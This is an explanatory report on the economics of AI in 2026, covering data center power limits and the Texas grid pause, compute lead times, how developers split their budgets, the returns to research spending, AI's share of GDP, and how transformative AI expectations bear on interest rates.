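A 200-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, and it runs close to full power day and night. Data centers used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that getting grid capacity, transmission lines and permits can take several years, which makes electricity a tighter limit than land in many places.

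The longest queue for grid connections that regulators have described publicly this year is in Texas. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects to the state's main grid, about 90 percent of them data centers. The requests totaled 474 gigawatts, while the grid's record hourly demand, set on July 22, was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

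Developers will never build much of this. In September, the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the larger requests to decide which to include in its first group study, "Batch Zero". The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports the result:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier, needing further study | 158 | 127.9 |
| Left out of Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

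A place in the queue costs little compared with a data center. Most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt project, which would cost about $41 billion to build and equip at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. A developer can afford to apply at several sites and build at one. But the top tier alone equals almost three quarters of the state's record demand, so the queue would still be very long without speculative projects.

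### The Texas pause and local opposition

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and ERCOT to audit data centers seeking a grid connection. ERCOT immediately paused Batch Zero. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, so the order could delay completed buildings as well as plans. The audit will cover up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals (Cobler, 2026), which is far fewer than the whole queue.

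The audit covers local complaints as well as grid reliability. Developers must report how much water they will use, which tax breaks they receive and how they will limit noise, light and traffic, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On September 21, Abbott added a second pause, which stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centers.

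Texas had ended only the environmental part of its freeze, although some reports in November claimed it had lifted the freeze entirely. The environmental agency was issuing permits again by November 16, but on November 28 there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT must file two reports by December 10, one about which projects can stay in Batch Zero and the other about the projects' effects on communities. The regulator plans to discuss both reports on December 17.

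Delays like this are expensive for owners who have already installed their chips. If the $8.2 billion data center described earlier waited four months for power, its owner would lose about $500 million to depreciation while earning nothing from the chips.

The pause might also speed up serious projects, which could get their connections sooner if ERCOT removes the speculative ones. The regulator's staff have proposed a standard contract that would discourage speculative requests by making large users pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid.

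Many state and local governments offer sales tax exemptions to attract data centers, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites research finding that these subsidies affect where companies build. A developer that meets opposition in one state can move to another, though it may have to find a new site, apply for new permits and join a new queue for a grid connection.

### Ways around the limits

A data center with its own power plant may not need to wait for a grid connection. The Texas order might not apply to projects that get all their power on site and never connect to ERCOT's grid, or to projects in the roughly 50 counties outside that grid. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advise developers who need power quickly to consider these options.

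A developer that generates power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but has to wait for a power plant to be built. Epoch AI estimates that a very large plant takes two to three years to build, and American plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six. The developer also needs fuel and environmental permits, so the second Texas pause could have delayed a project that had avoided the first. Reopening a closed plant can be faster, and there is a plan to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

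Developers can also build where power is available. Training a model doesn't need to happen close to users, so companies can do it at remote sites. They can build a very large campus in stages and open the first buildings while work continues on the others.

The best-known example of fast construction is Colossus, a data center with more than 100,000 chips that xAI built in 122 days. Epoch AI says a project of that size typically takes about two years. xAI did not have to wait for a new chip factory. A company can build faster than its competitors by using existing equipment, but the industry as a whole cannot expand faster than its suppliers.

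### Epoch AI's estimate of lead times

Epoch AI argues that these delays will slow the growth of compute even if companies are willing to spend more. It defines lead time as the time between planning a project for a new AI model and releasing the model. As a laboratory needs more compute, it has to wait for slower parts of the supply chain:

| What the laboratory must do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
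|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The amounts in the table are the laboratory's investment in compute, not the price of the building. Epoch AI thinks existing chip factories may no longer be able to supply enough compute once a single laboratory wants $300 billion of it. The estimate of four to five years for a new factory includes time for permits and agrees with what SK Group's chairman said about memory wafers.

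From this table, Epoch AI estimates that lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. The estimate depends heavily on the last row. Lead time grows by about 15 months per tenfold increase between buying chips and building a new factory, but by only about eight months between buying chips and expanding a factory.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025 and that the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects the cluster around 2035.

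The delay reaches five years because Epoch AI expects companies to expand in stages, with each stage taking longer than the last. If OpenAI instead ordered everything in advance, it would be less than two years late, since the 67-fold increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion adds only 1.8 years to the lead time.

The following calculation gives about the same result. OpenAI needs a little over five steps of 2.2-fold growth to reach $1 trillion. Suppose a step takes one year at first, and lead time grows by a year with each tenfold increase in compute, so that the last step takes almost three years. The steps then take about ten years in total instead of five. If lead time grows by eight months per tenfold increase, the delay is a little over three years. At four months, which Epoch AI also considers plausible, it is about a year and a half.

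### Why investors would expand in stages

Suppose a company can build a $300 billion cluster that has a 40 percent chance of being worth $600 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. If it commits all the money at once, it loses $60 billion on average. Now suppose it can spend the first $30 billion on a smaller cluster that will show whether the full one would succeed. If the result is good, it finishes the full cluster and gains $300 billion; if not, it stops and loses $30 billion. Its average gain is then $102 billion.

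The company does better to wait for the first result from the smaller cluster, but that cluster must first be built and tested. Longer lead times therefore slow the whole expansion. Unlike the planner in GATE, investors don't know in advance what the money will achieve, so they also hesitate to commit very large sums at once. Epoch AI notes that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024.

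Microsoft has kept some ability to expand in stages. Hood said it could slow its purchases of servers if demand changed, delay construction, or install chips in a new building gradually, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026). About 75 percent of its capital spending in the third quarter went to short-lived equipment such as chips, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. It can cut this spending faster than it can abandon a half-finished building.

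Investors may not have to wait for each cluster to open, however. A cloud company can see every month whether its customers want more computing power, and can order the next data center while the current one is under construction. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, though it acknowledges that better benchmarks or forecasts of AI's economic value could also inform investors earlier. It mentions several ways to shorten lead times too, such as applying for permits before the funding is in place, starting a large government program, or automating construction.

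### The predicted slowdown and spending in 2026

Capital spending has sped up since Epoch AI made its forecast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Wachter and Wachter put their spending growth in 2025 at about 64 percent. But part of the latest increase came from higher prices. If all four companies paid about 15 percent more for their equipment, as Microsoft expected to, they bought about 60 percent more of it.

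Epoch AI's forecast concerns the compute available to one laboratory, so Anthropic's accounts are a closer test of it than these figures. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew more than fourfold in a year, from a little over $2 billion to about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About $5 billion of the latter went to short-term rentals at high prices. Even if these rentals cost twice the normal price, the amount of compute more than tripled, compared with the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI took as its starting trend.

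Anthropic could grow this fast because it rented chips that other companies had already ordered and installed. This will be harder to repeat as it becomes a larger part of the market. A laboratory that uses 5 percent of the world's AI compute can triple its share by outbidding others, but one that already uses 40 percent can't, because three times that share would exceed the world's total.

It may also be too early to judge Epoch AI's forecast. Most of the equipment that companies installed in 2026 came from earlier orders, and the longest delays in the forecast's table are for investments of $300 billion by a single laboratory. Epoch AI also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because laboratories could use more of their existing compute for training.

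Spending growth shows some signs of slowing in 2027. Fitzgerald forecasts that the four companies will spend $1 trillion that year, about 37 percent more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance, whereas that guidance is roughly double what they spent in 2025. Supply limits could explain slower growth, but so could investors' reluctance to fund larger cash shortfalls. Prices would help show whether supply is the cause. If it is, memory and chips should stay expensive as spending growth slows, but if companies are running out of money or demand is weakening, prices should fall.

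## What additional money buys in AI research

AI developers spend most of their research money on compute, and most of that compute runs experiments the public never sees. Each additional dollar usually buys less progress than the one before, because errors fall slowly as compute grows, experienced researchers are scarce, and new ideas become harder to find. AI that can do research could ease the shortage of researchers, but it also needs chips.

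### How developers divide their budgets

Epoch AI has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| Share of total costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
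| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

All three companies spent more on research and training compute than on anything else. MiniMax spent about $3 on this compute for every dollar it spent on staff, and Z.ai spent about $2.50. The breakdown doesn't list data separately. Developers generate some of their training data with their own models, and the cost of generating it counts as research compute.

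The Anthropic column, which relies on press reports and probably leaves out some costs, puts compute at 70 percent of the total. Anthropic's later stock-market filing implies a share of about 56 percent for the first nine months of 2025. The share was almost the same a year later, when compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion total, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

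Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers and at most 7 percent to free users. At least 66 percent, or $5.9 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of its AI model, Claude. This spending was about $1.2 billion a year earlier, so it grew almost fivefold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled.

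OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so an even split would give research and training about $25 billion.

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers use, counting both owned and rented chips, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. Its electrical capacity grew only about tenfold, since newer chips do more work per watt. Google DeepMind may have had as much compute as OpenAI, but the estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the comparison uses each chip's theoretical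 speed, which real workloads rarely reach.

Even within research, the training run that produces a finished model is a small part of the cost. Developers also use compute to run experiments at different scales, generate synthetic data, test ideas before using them in a large run, and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

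Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on experiments and $1 billion on the final run. A rival that learns which ideas worked could build a similar model for little more than $1 billion. The developer that pays for the failed experiments therefore needs some lead over its rivals to earn the money back.

### Errors fall slowly as compute grows

Developers often measure a language model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss followed a power law over a very wide range of training compute:

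loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). A hundred times the compute lowers it by 21 percent, and halving it would take about a million times as much. If OpenAI had enlarged its training runs 17-fold, in line with its total compute, that alone would have lowered the loss by about 13 percent in two years.

The exponent depends on whether one counts all of a model's loss or only the part that can be removed. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated out this part in 2022. By their published exponents, ten times the compute cuts the rest by about 30 percent. This removable loss still follows a power law, so each further 30 percent cut requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

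A small fall in errors can still be worth a lot. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task, and any mistake makes it fail. It will finish 37 percent of its tasks. If the error rate falls by 11 percent, to 0.89 percent, it will finish 41 percent. On tasks of 500 steps, the same change raises its success rate from 0.66 to 1.14 percent, an increase of nearly three quarters. Loss differs from the rate of mistakes in a task, so these figures only illustrate why diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in revenue.

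### Why money raises pay faster than headcount

A developer can order more chips and expect them in a year or two, but training a researcher to run large experiments takes much longer. If all developers raise their hiring budgets at once, they mostly bid for the same people.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and it doubles the budget to $2 billion. If it has to raise everyone's pay to $1.67 million to attract new people, it can afford 1,200 researchers, only 20 percent more than before.

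Companies appear to bid very large sums for some of the best-known researchers. In 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. One offer is weak evidence about ordinary pay, but it suggests that Meta thought the right person was worth more than many ordinary hires.

Anthropic has still managed to hire quickly. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170 percent more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose by 329 percent over the first nine months of the year. Compute costs grew faster than staff, as expected if people are harder to get than chips. But the headcount includes sales and office staff, so it doesn't measure how many researchers Anthropic hired.

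A company can also grow by hiring from other employers, which adds nothing to the world's supply of researchers. Wells describes a 2025 study by economists in Denmark and France, who found that young AI researchers at leading universities had been moving to company laboratories over the past decade. After the move, they produced less novel and less influential exploratory science. Part of that drop could reflect secrecy, because companies publish less of their work. But if exploratory work really declines, the companies are making progress now partly by giving up ideas they would otherwise have had later.

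Higher pay should eventually draw more people into the field, including new students and physicists and software engineers who can retrain. This helps more if the boom lasts ten years rather than three.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Even if a developer has enough people and chips, its next improvement may take more work than the last. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) calculates that keeping up this pace came to require 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The paper measures effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which removes the effect of rising pay.

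An 18-fold rise over about 43 years is roughly 7 percent a year. If a company raised its research effort by 50 percent and then held it there, progress would speed up at first but return to its original pace after about six years. To maintain the faster pace, the company would have to keep adding effort.

The same figures imply that each doubling of transistor numbers took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If AI algorithms followed this pattern and their efficiency doubled every 9 to 16 months (the range of estimates cited in GATE), research effort would have to grow by 11 to 20 percent a year to keep progress steady. Leading developers have increased their research spending far faster than that. If algorithmic progress has not sped up much in response, ideas in AI are getting harder to find much faster than they did in chips, or spending is a poor measure of effort because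 so much of it goes to the scarcest inputs.

### Can compute replace researchers?

If researchers are scarce, a developer can try to use more compute instead. For example, it might test 50 versions of a method automatically rather than pay an expert to pick the most promising one. This works well if compute and researchers are substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If they are complements, extra chips sit idle or run poor experiments unless there are people to design the experiments and interpret the results.

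A common way to write this is

R = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is research output, K is research compute and L is research labor, each as a multiple of its starting level. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. They are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. As σ approaches zero, research output depends only on whichever is scarcer.

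Suppose a developer doubles its compute and hires nobody. If σ is 1, research output rises by 41 percent. If σ is 0.5, it rises by 33 percent, and if σ is close to zero, by nothing. The differences are much larger when compute grows a great deal:

| Research output when only compute grows | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the compute | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
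| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1.0 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |

When σ is 0.5, buying more chips can at most double a developer's output. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, the middle case, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute. If compute doubles every six months, research capacity then doubles every twelve.

The equal weights in the formula are also an assumption. At MiniMax and Z.ai, compute made up nearly three quarters of spending on research compute and staff. With a weight of three quarters on compute and σ equal to 1, doubling compute would raise output by 68 percent, and doubling labor would raise it by 19 percent.

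Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how four AI laboratories responded to changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If this relative price halves, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will buy much more compute per researcher. It would use about six times as much at a σ of 2.58, twice as much at a σ of 1, and the same amount at a σ of zero.

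In their first specification, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In their second, they got −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in this model, so the estimate is effectively zero, meaning that neither could replace the other.

The two specifications give different results because they measure compute differently. The first measures all research compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. The second measures how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its best models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though a unit of compute became cheaper.

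A laboratory with enough compute for 100 large experiments might double its compute while the compute needed to train its best model also doubles. It then has twice as much research compute but can still run only 100 experiments at the scale of its best model. Total compute is the better measure of its progress if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, because methods that work in small models usually work in large ones. If important problems appear only at full scale, the number of large experiments is the better measure.

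Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on data from only four laboratories, which may have bought more compute for reasons other than its price. In 2020, for instance, the scaling laws gave them a new reason to train larger models, and their response could be misread as substitution under the first specification. The true value may also lie between the two estimates, if small experiments are sufficient for some questions and useless for others.

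### How much AI adds to AI research

If AI can do part of a researcher's work, a developer can add research labor by buying compute, and the shortage of experienced staff matters less. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* repeats the company's claim that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

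Writing code is only part of research, so research as a whole has not become 45 times faster. If programming took 30 percent of a project's time and became 45 times faster, while the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. It is also easy to produce code nobody needs, so the amount of code can rise without any gain in research.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that tries to measure AI's role in research more directly. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on how well Claude judges its own work. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

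If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the staff moved to the other 74 percent, the work would go at most 1.35 times as fast. That is close to Davidson's guess of a 1.3-fold speedup at 20 percent automation. The calculation assumes that the tasks are done in fixed proportions. The gain could be larger if Claude's cheap labor also let Anthropic attempt projects it would never have paid people to do.

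According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, use worth $1,000 a month would be worth about $1 million a month after ten months, so the growth must slow before long. This growth is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much sooner their projects succeed.

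A shortage of compute for experiments can still limit what more AI labor adds. If the production function weights labor and compute equally, the table above also applies with the two swapped. If AI multiplies research labor by ten and compute stays the same, research output rises 4.6-fold when σ is 2.58 and not at all when σ is near zero. AI researchers also run on the same chips as the experiments, so adding more AI researchers leaves a developer with less compute for experiments.

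For AI research to keep accelerating by itself, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner. Suppose AI does all the research labor, and a better algorithm makes it 10 percent more efficient. The same chips can then run 10 percent more AI researchers. If labor and compute have equal weights in producing research, output rises by about 5 percent. Progress speeds up if the next 10 percent gain needs less than 5 percent more research than the last one, and slows down if it needs more. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is below 1, the boost from each further gain also shrinks as labor grows relative to compute.

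Nobody has measured how quickly AI research is getting harder well enough to say whether the feedback from AI speeding up its own research is strong enough to sustain itself. Even if it is too weak, more money can keep progress fast because developers buy more chips each year. When spending stops growing, progress slows if the feedback is weak, but could continue on the chips already installed if it is strong.

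### Better algorithms and the demand for chips

Some progress in AI research comes from more efficient algorithms. In 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but learned from more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on most tests and was cheaper to run.

Greater efficiency may lead customers to use so much more AI that total demand for compute rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. If the compute behind each task also fell by 40 percent, customers would have to run at least two thirds more tasks before Anthropic needed more chips to serve them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that use across the industry was growing faster than the cost of compute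 was falling, so total spending kept rising.

In research, the effect of better algorithms on compute spending depends on σ, the same elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate. Suppose better algorithms halve the cost of an experiment while the number of researchers and their pay stay the same. If σ is 2.58, the developer wants about six times as many experiments per researcher and spends three times as much on compute. If σ is near zero, its researchers have no use for more experiments, and it spends half as much on compute.

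Developers can also use the savings to make their best models larger, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so. Each experiment at the frontier then costs as much as before, and demand for chips need not fall even if compute and researchers are complements.

So far, developers have spent more on compute even as their algorithms improved. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors and customers gave both companies rapidly growing sums during those years, so this spending doesn't show what they would do on a fixed budget. A developer that could no longer raise more money might use better algorithms to keep improving its models with the chips it already had.

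## How large AI spending could become relative to the economy

AI spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Data centers use workers and materials that other industries could use, so if AI's share of the economy keeps growing, a shrinking share of these resources is left for everything else.

Wachter and Wachter estimate AI spending at $755 billion in 2026. If it doubled every year, it would reach $1.5 trillion in 2027, $3 trillion in 2028 and $6 trillion in 2029. It would then equal all private fixed investment in the United States, which is now about $5.5 trillion a year and would be about $6 trillion in 2029 if it grew 3 percent annually. By 2032 AI spending would be $48 trillion, more than the country's total output.

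This is an illustration, not a forecast. Like the earlier shares of GDP, it compares worldwide spending with American totals. World output is a little over $100 trillion, so $6 trillion would be about 6 percent of it. But if the doubling continued, AI spending would exceed world output by 2034, only two years after it exceeded U.S. output.

### How quickly the share rises

If AI spending grows at a rate g and the economy at a rate n, then

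next year's share = this year's share × (1 + g) / (1 + n)

The table starts with AI spending at 2.4 percent of US GDP in 2026 and assumes that the economy grows 3 percent a year. Fitzgerald's forecast for 2027 implies that spending will grow about 37 percent.

| Annual growth of AI spending | Years to reach 5% of GDP | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 17.5%, the share of all private fixed investment |
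|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 37% | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 9.3 | 13.0 |

AI spending would not take much longer to reach a tenth of GDP if the economy grew faster. If AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year and AI spending still grew 37 percent a year, it would take six and a half years instead of five.

Most forecasters expect AI spending to grow much more slowly than doubling every year. Dolan's *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion over five years, an average of about $1.5 trillion a year.

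In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI investment could reach almost $5.8 trillion in 2029 alone if a second jump in productivity arrived that year and firms expanded immediately. The model allows this because it assumes investors around the world will supply any amount of money at a fixed required return. In reality, people would have to give up that much in other goods, or the economy would have to produce more.

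### Where the resources would come from

By definition, an economy's investment equals what it produces and does not consume, plus what it gets from abroad:

AI investment + other investment = output − household consumption − government purchases + net imports

Suppose a country produces $100 of goods and services. Households consume $68, the government buys $17, and investors use $18. The $3 beyond what the country produces comes from net imports, which are imports minus exports. If AI investment rises by $10, the resources can come from four places.

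| Source of the extra $10 | What changes | Likely signs |
|---|---|---|
| Less consumption | Households consume $58 instead of $68 | Higher interest rates that encourage saving, or higher taxes |
| Less other investment | Other investors build $10 less | Higher interest rates and building costs, canceled projects |
| Foreign saving | Net imports rise from $3 to $13 | A larger trade deficit and more foreign ownership of shares and bonds |
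| Faster growth | The country produces $110 | Higher output per worker, less pressure on prices |

So far, the clearest sign that AI is displacing other spending is weaker investment elsewhere. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of American GDP since 2018, despite the surge in data centers. The shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have fallen. AI is only part of the explanation, because the US Federal Reserve has also kept interest rates high to fight inflation.

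American households have not freed up resources for AI investment by consuming less. Their saving rate is near its historical low, partly because the AI boom has made shareholders richer. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 80 percent between November 2022 and late July 2026. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimates that households spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. He estimates that this extra consumption equals 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP a year. Optimism about AI therefore raises both consumption and AI investment, which leaves fewer resources for other investment.

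Some other buyers already pay more. Horwich reports that Apple raised the price of its iPad Air by 25 percent in June, and that Nintendo also blamed expensive memory when it raised the price of its game console. Steel makers complain that data centers raise their electricity costs, although data center construction also lets them charge more for steel.

Foreign saving can pay for more AI investment in one country but not in the whole world. If a Japanese insurer buys Alphabet's bonds instead of lending to a Japanese factory, the factory may have to pay more to borrow. As AI investment takes up more of the world's economy, countries can rely less on each other's savings.

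Evidence that productivity growth has sped up is mixed. Wells reports that output per hour in American businesses rose 2.2 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. But Horwich finds no clear boom in three broader sets of figures, and one of them, which adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment, has trended down since 2024. McKay doubts that the early gains will make data centers easier to build, because writing software faster with AI does not increase the supply of electricians.

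Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". This would be true if the workers and money used for data centers would otherwise have been idle. If some had gone into houses and factories instead, output would have fallen by less. The decline in housing's share suggests that at least some would have gone there.

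### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Economists can also infer investors' expectations about AI from real interest rates, which are rates adjusted for inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. In both cases people have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings.

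If people are certain about how fast they will get richer, the standard formula is approximately

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + p

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The parameter p is the annual chance of an event that makes savings worthless, such as human extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters.

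Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, g is 2 percent and p is zero. The real rate is then 3 percent. If people come to expect 10 percent growth, the rate rises to 11 percent. If they instead expect a 2 percent chance of extinction each year, the rate rises to 5 percent.

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They thought investors were either right that transformative AI was unlikely within that period or badly underestimating how soon it would come.

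Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, people might save more now if they expect AI to make it possible to buy an extra twenty years of healthy life in 2045. Many people may also expect no share of the gains. In Chen's model of AI shares as insurance, the economy grows but the typical household becomes poorer, which gives it a reason to save. McKay doubts that many people connect a richer economy with becoming richer themselves.

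*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise. The model assumes that households' wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much of the new AI labor they control, so they compete for wealth beforehand. Even under moderate versions of that assumption, this competition raises interest rates substantially before the AI exists.

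### What bond markets have done

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bonds around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading laboratories released major models. If each release had made transformative AI seem closer, yields (the interest rates bonds pay at their current price) should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Yields on inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds fell similarly.

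The simple formula implies that the average release either lowered the expected annual chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, or lowered expected consumption growth by 0.13/γ points. Andrews and Farboodi cannot distinguish extinction from abundance because both make a bond worthless to its owner.

The result is hard to attribute to AI alone. The study compares yields with their level 15 trading days before each release and follows them until 15 trading days after it. These periods cover much of the two years, so they also include a lot of other economic news. Yields also began to fall before the releases, which could be because some outside experts had early access to the models or because of unrelated news. The statistical tests assume that the release dates are effectively random.

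In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the bond manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra return that investors want for holding long-term bonds. It suggests that AI makes people want safe assets, which could keep interest rates low. PIMCO has a commercial interest in this view because its funds hold bonds that gain value when yields fall.

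Model releases may lower interest rates even while data center construction raises them. Over the past two years, rates have risen a little. The New York Fed's estimate of the neutral rate, the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, rose from 1.36 percent in early 2025 to 1.65 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026).

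Analysts attribute the rise in interest rates to both AI investment and government borrowing. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) include both among the forces that could raise rates in the longer run. Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure* reports an investment firm's view that retiring workers are also reducing saving.

A rise of 0.3 percentage points is far too small to suggest that most investors expect explosive growth soon. If γ is 1, it would correspond to consumption growing only 0.3 points faster.

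### The half-point estimate

Wachter and Wachter also calculate how AI would affect interest rates. Their main figure is a rise of about half a percentage point, for which they assume that savers are moderately cautious and that AI eventually produces nearly all output. The rise is smaller in their milder scenarios.

| Scenario (risk aversion of 3) | Safe real interest rate | Change from no AI | Extra return investors require for risk |
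|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.63% | – | 0.39% |
| Moderate | 3.81% | +0.18 | 0.42% |
| Transformative | 4.00% | +0.37 | 0.55% |
| Singularity | 4.18% | +0.55 | 1.00% |
| AI produces nearly all output | 4.16% | +0.53 | 3.53% |

Rates rise so little because the gains come in rare jumps. Expecting to be richer on average makes people save less, but not knowing when or whether the jumps will come makes them save more. In the last scenario, rates rise by almost 2 points if savers are much less cautious (risk aversion of 1) and by under 0.1 points if they are much more cautious (risk aversion of 6).

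Government bond yields may rise even less. If AI makes the economy grow faster, governments can repay their debts more easily, so lenders demand less compensation for the risk of default. Wachter and Wachter think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in US yields.

Even a half-point rise could move a lot of resources toward AI, because it would reduce long-lived investments much more than investment in chips. Under the investment rule from earlier in the report, a dollar of chips would have to earn 40.5 cents a year instead of 40, and firms would want about 2 percent less AI capital. A dollar of ordinary capital would have to earn 12.5 cents instead of 12, and firms would want about 6 percent less. The United States has about $65 trillion of ordinary capital, so a 6 percent reduction would eventually be nearly $4 trillion.

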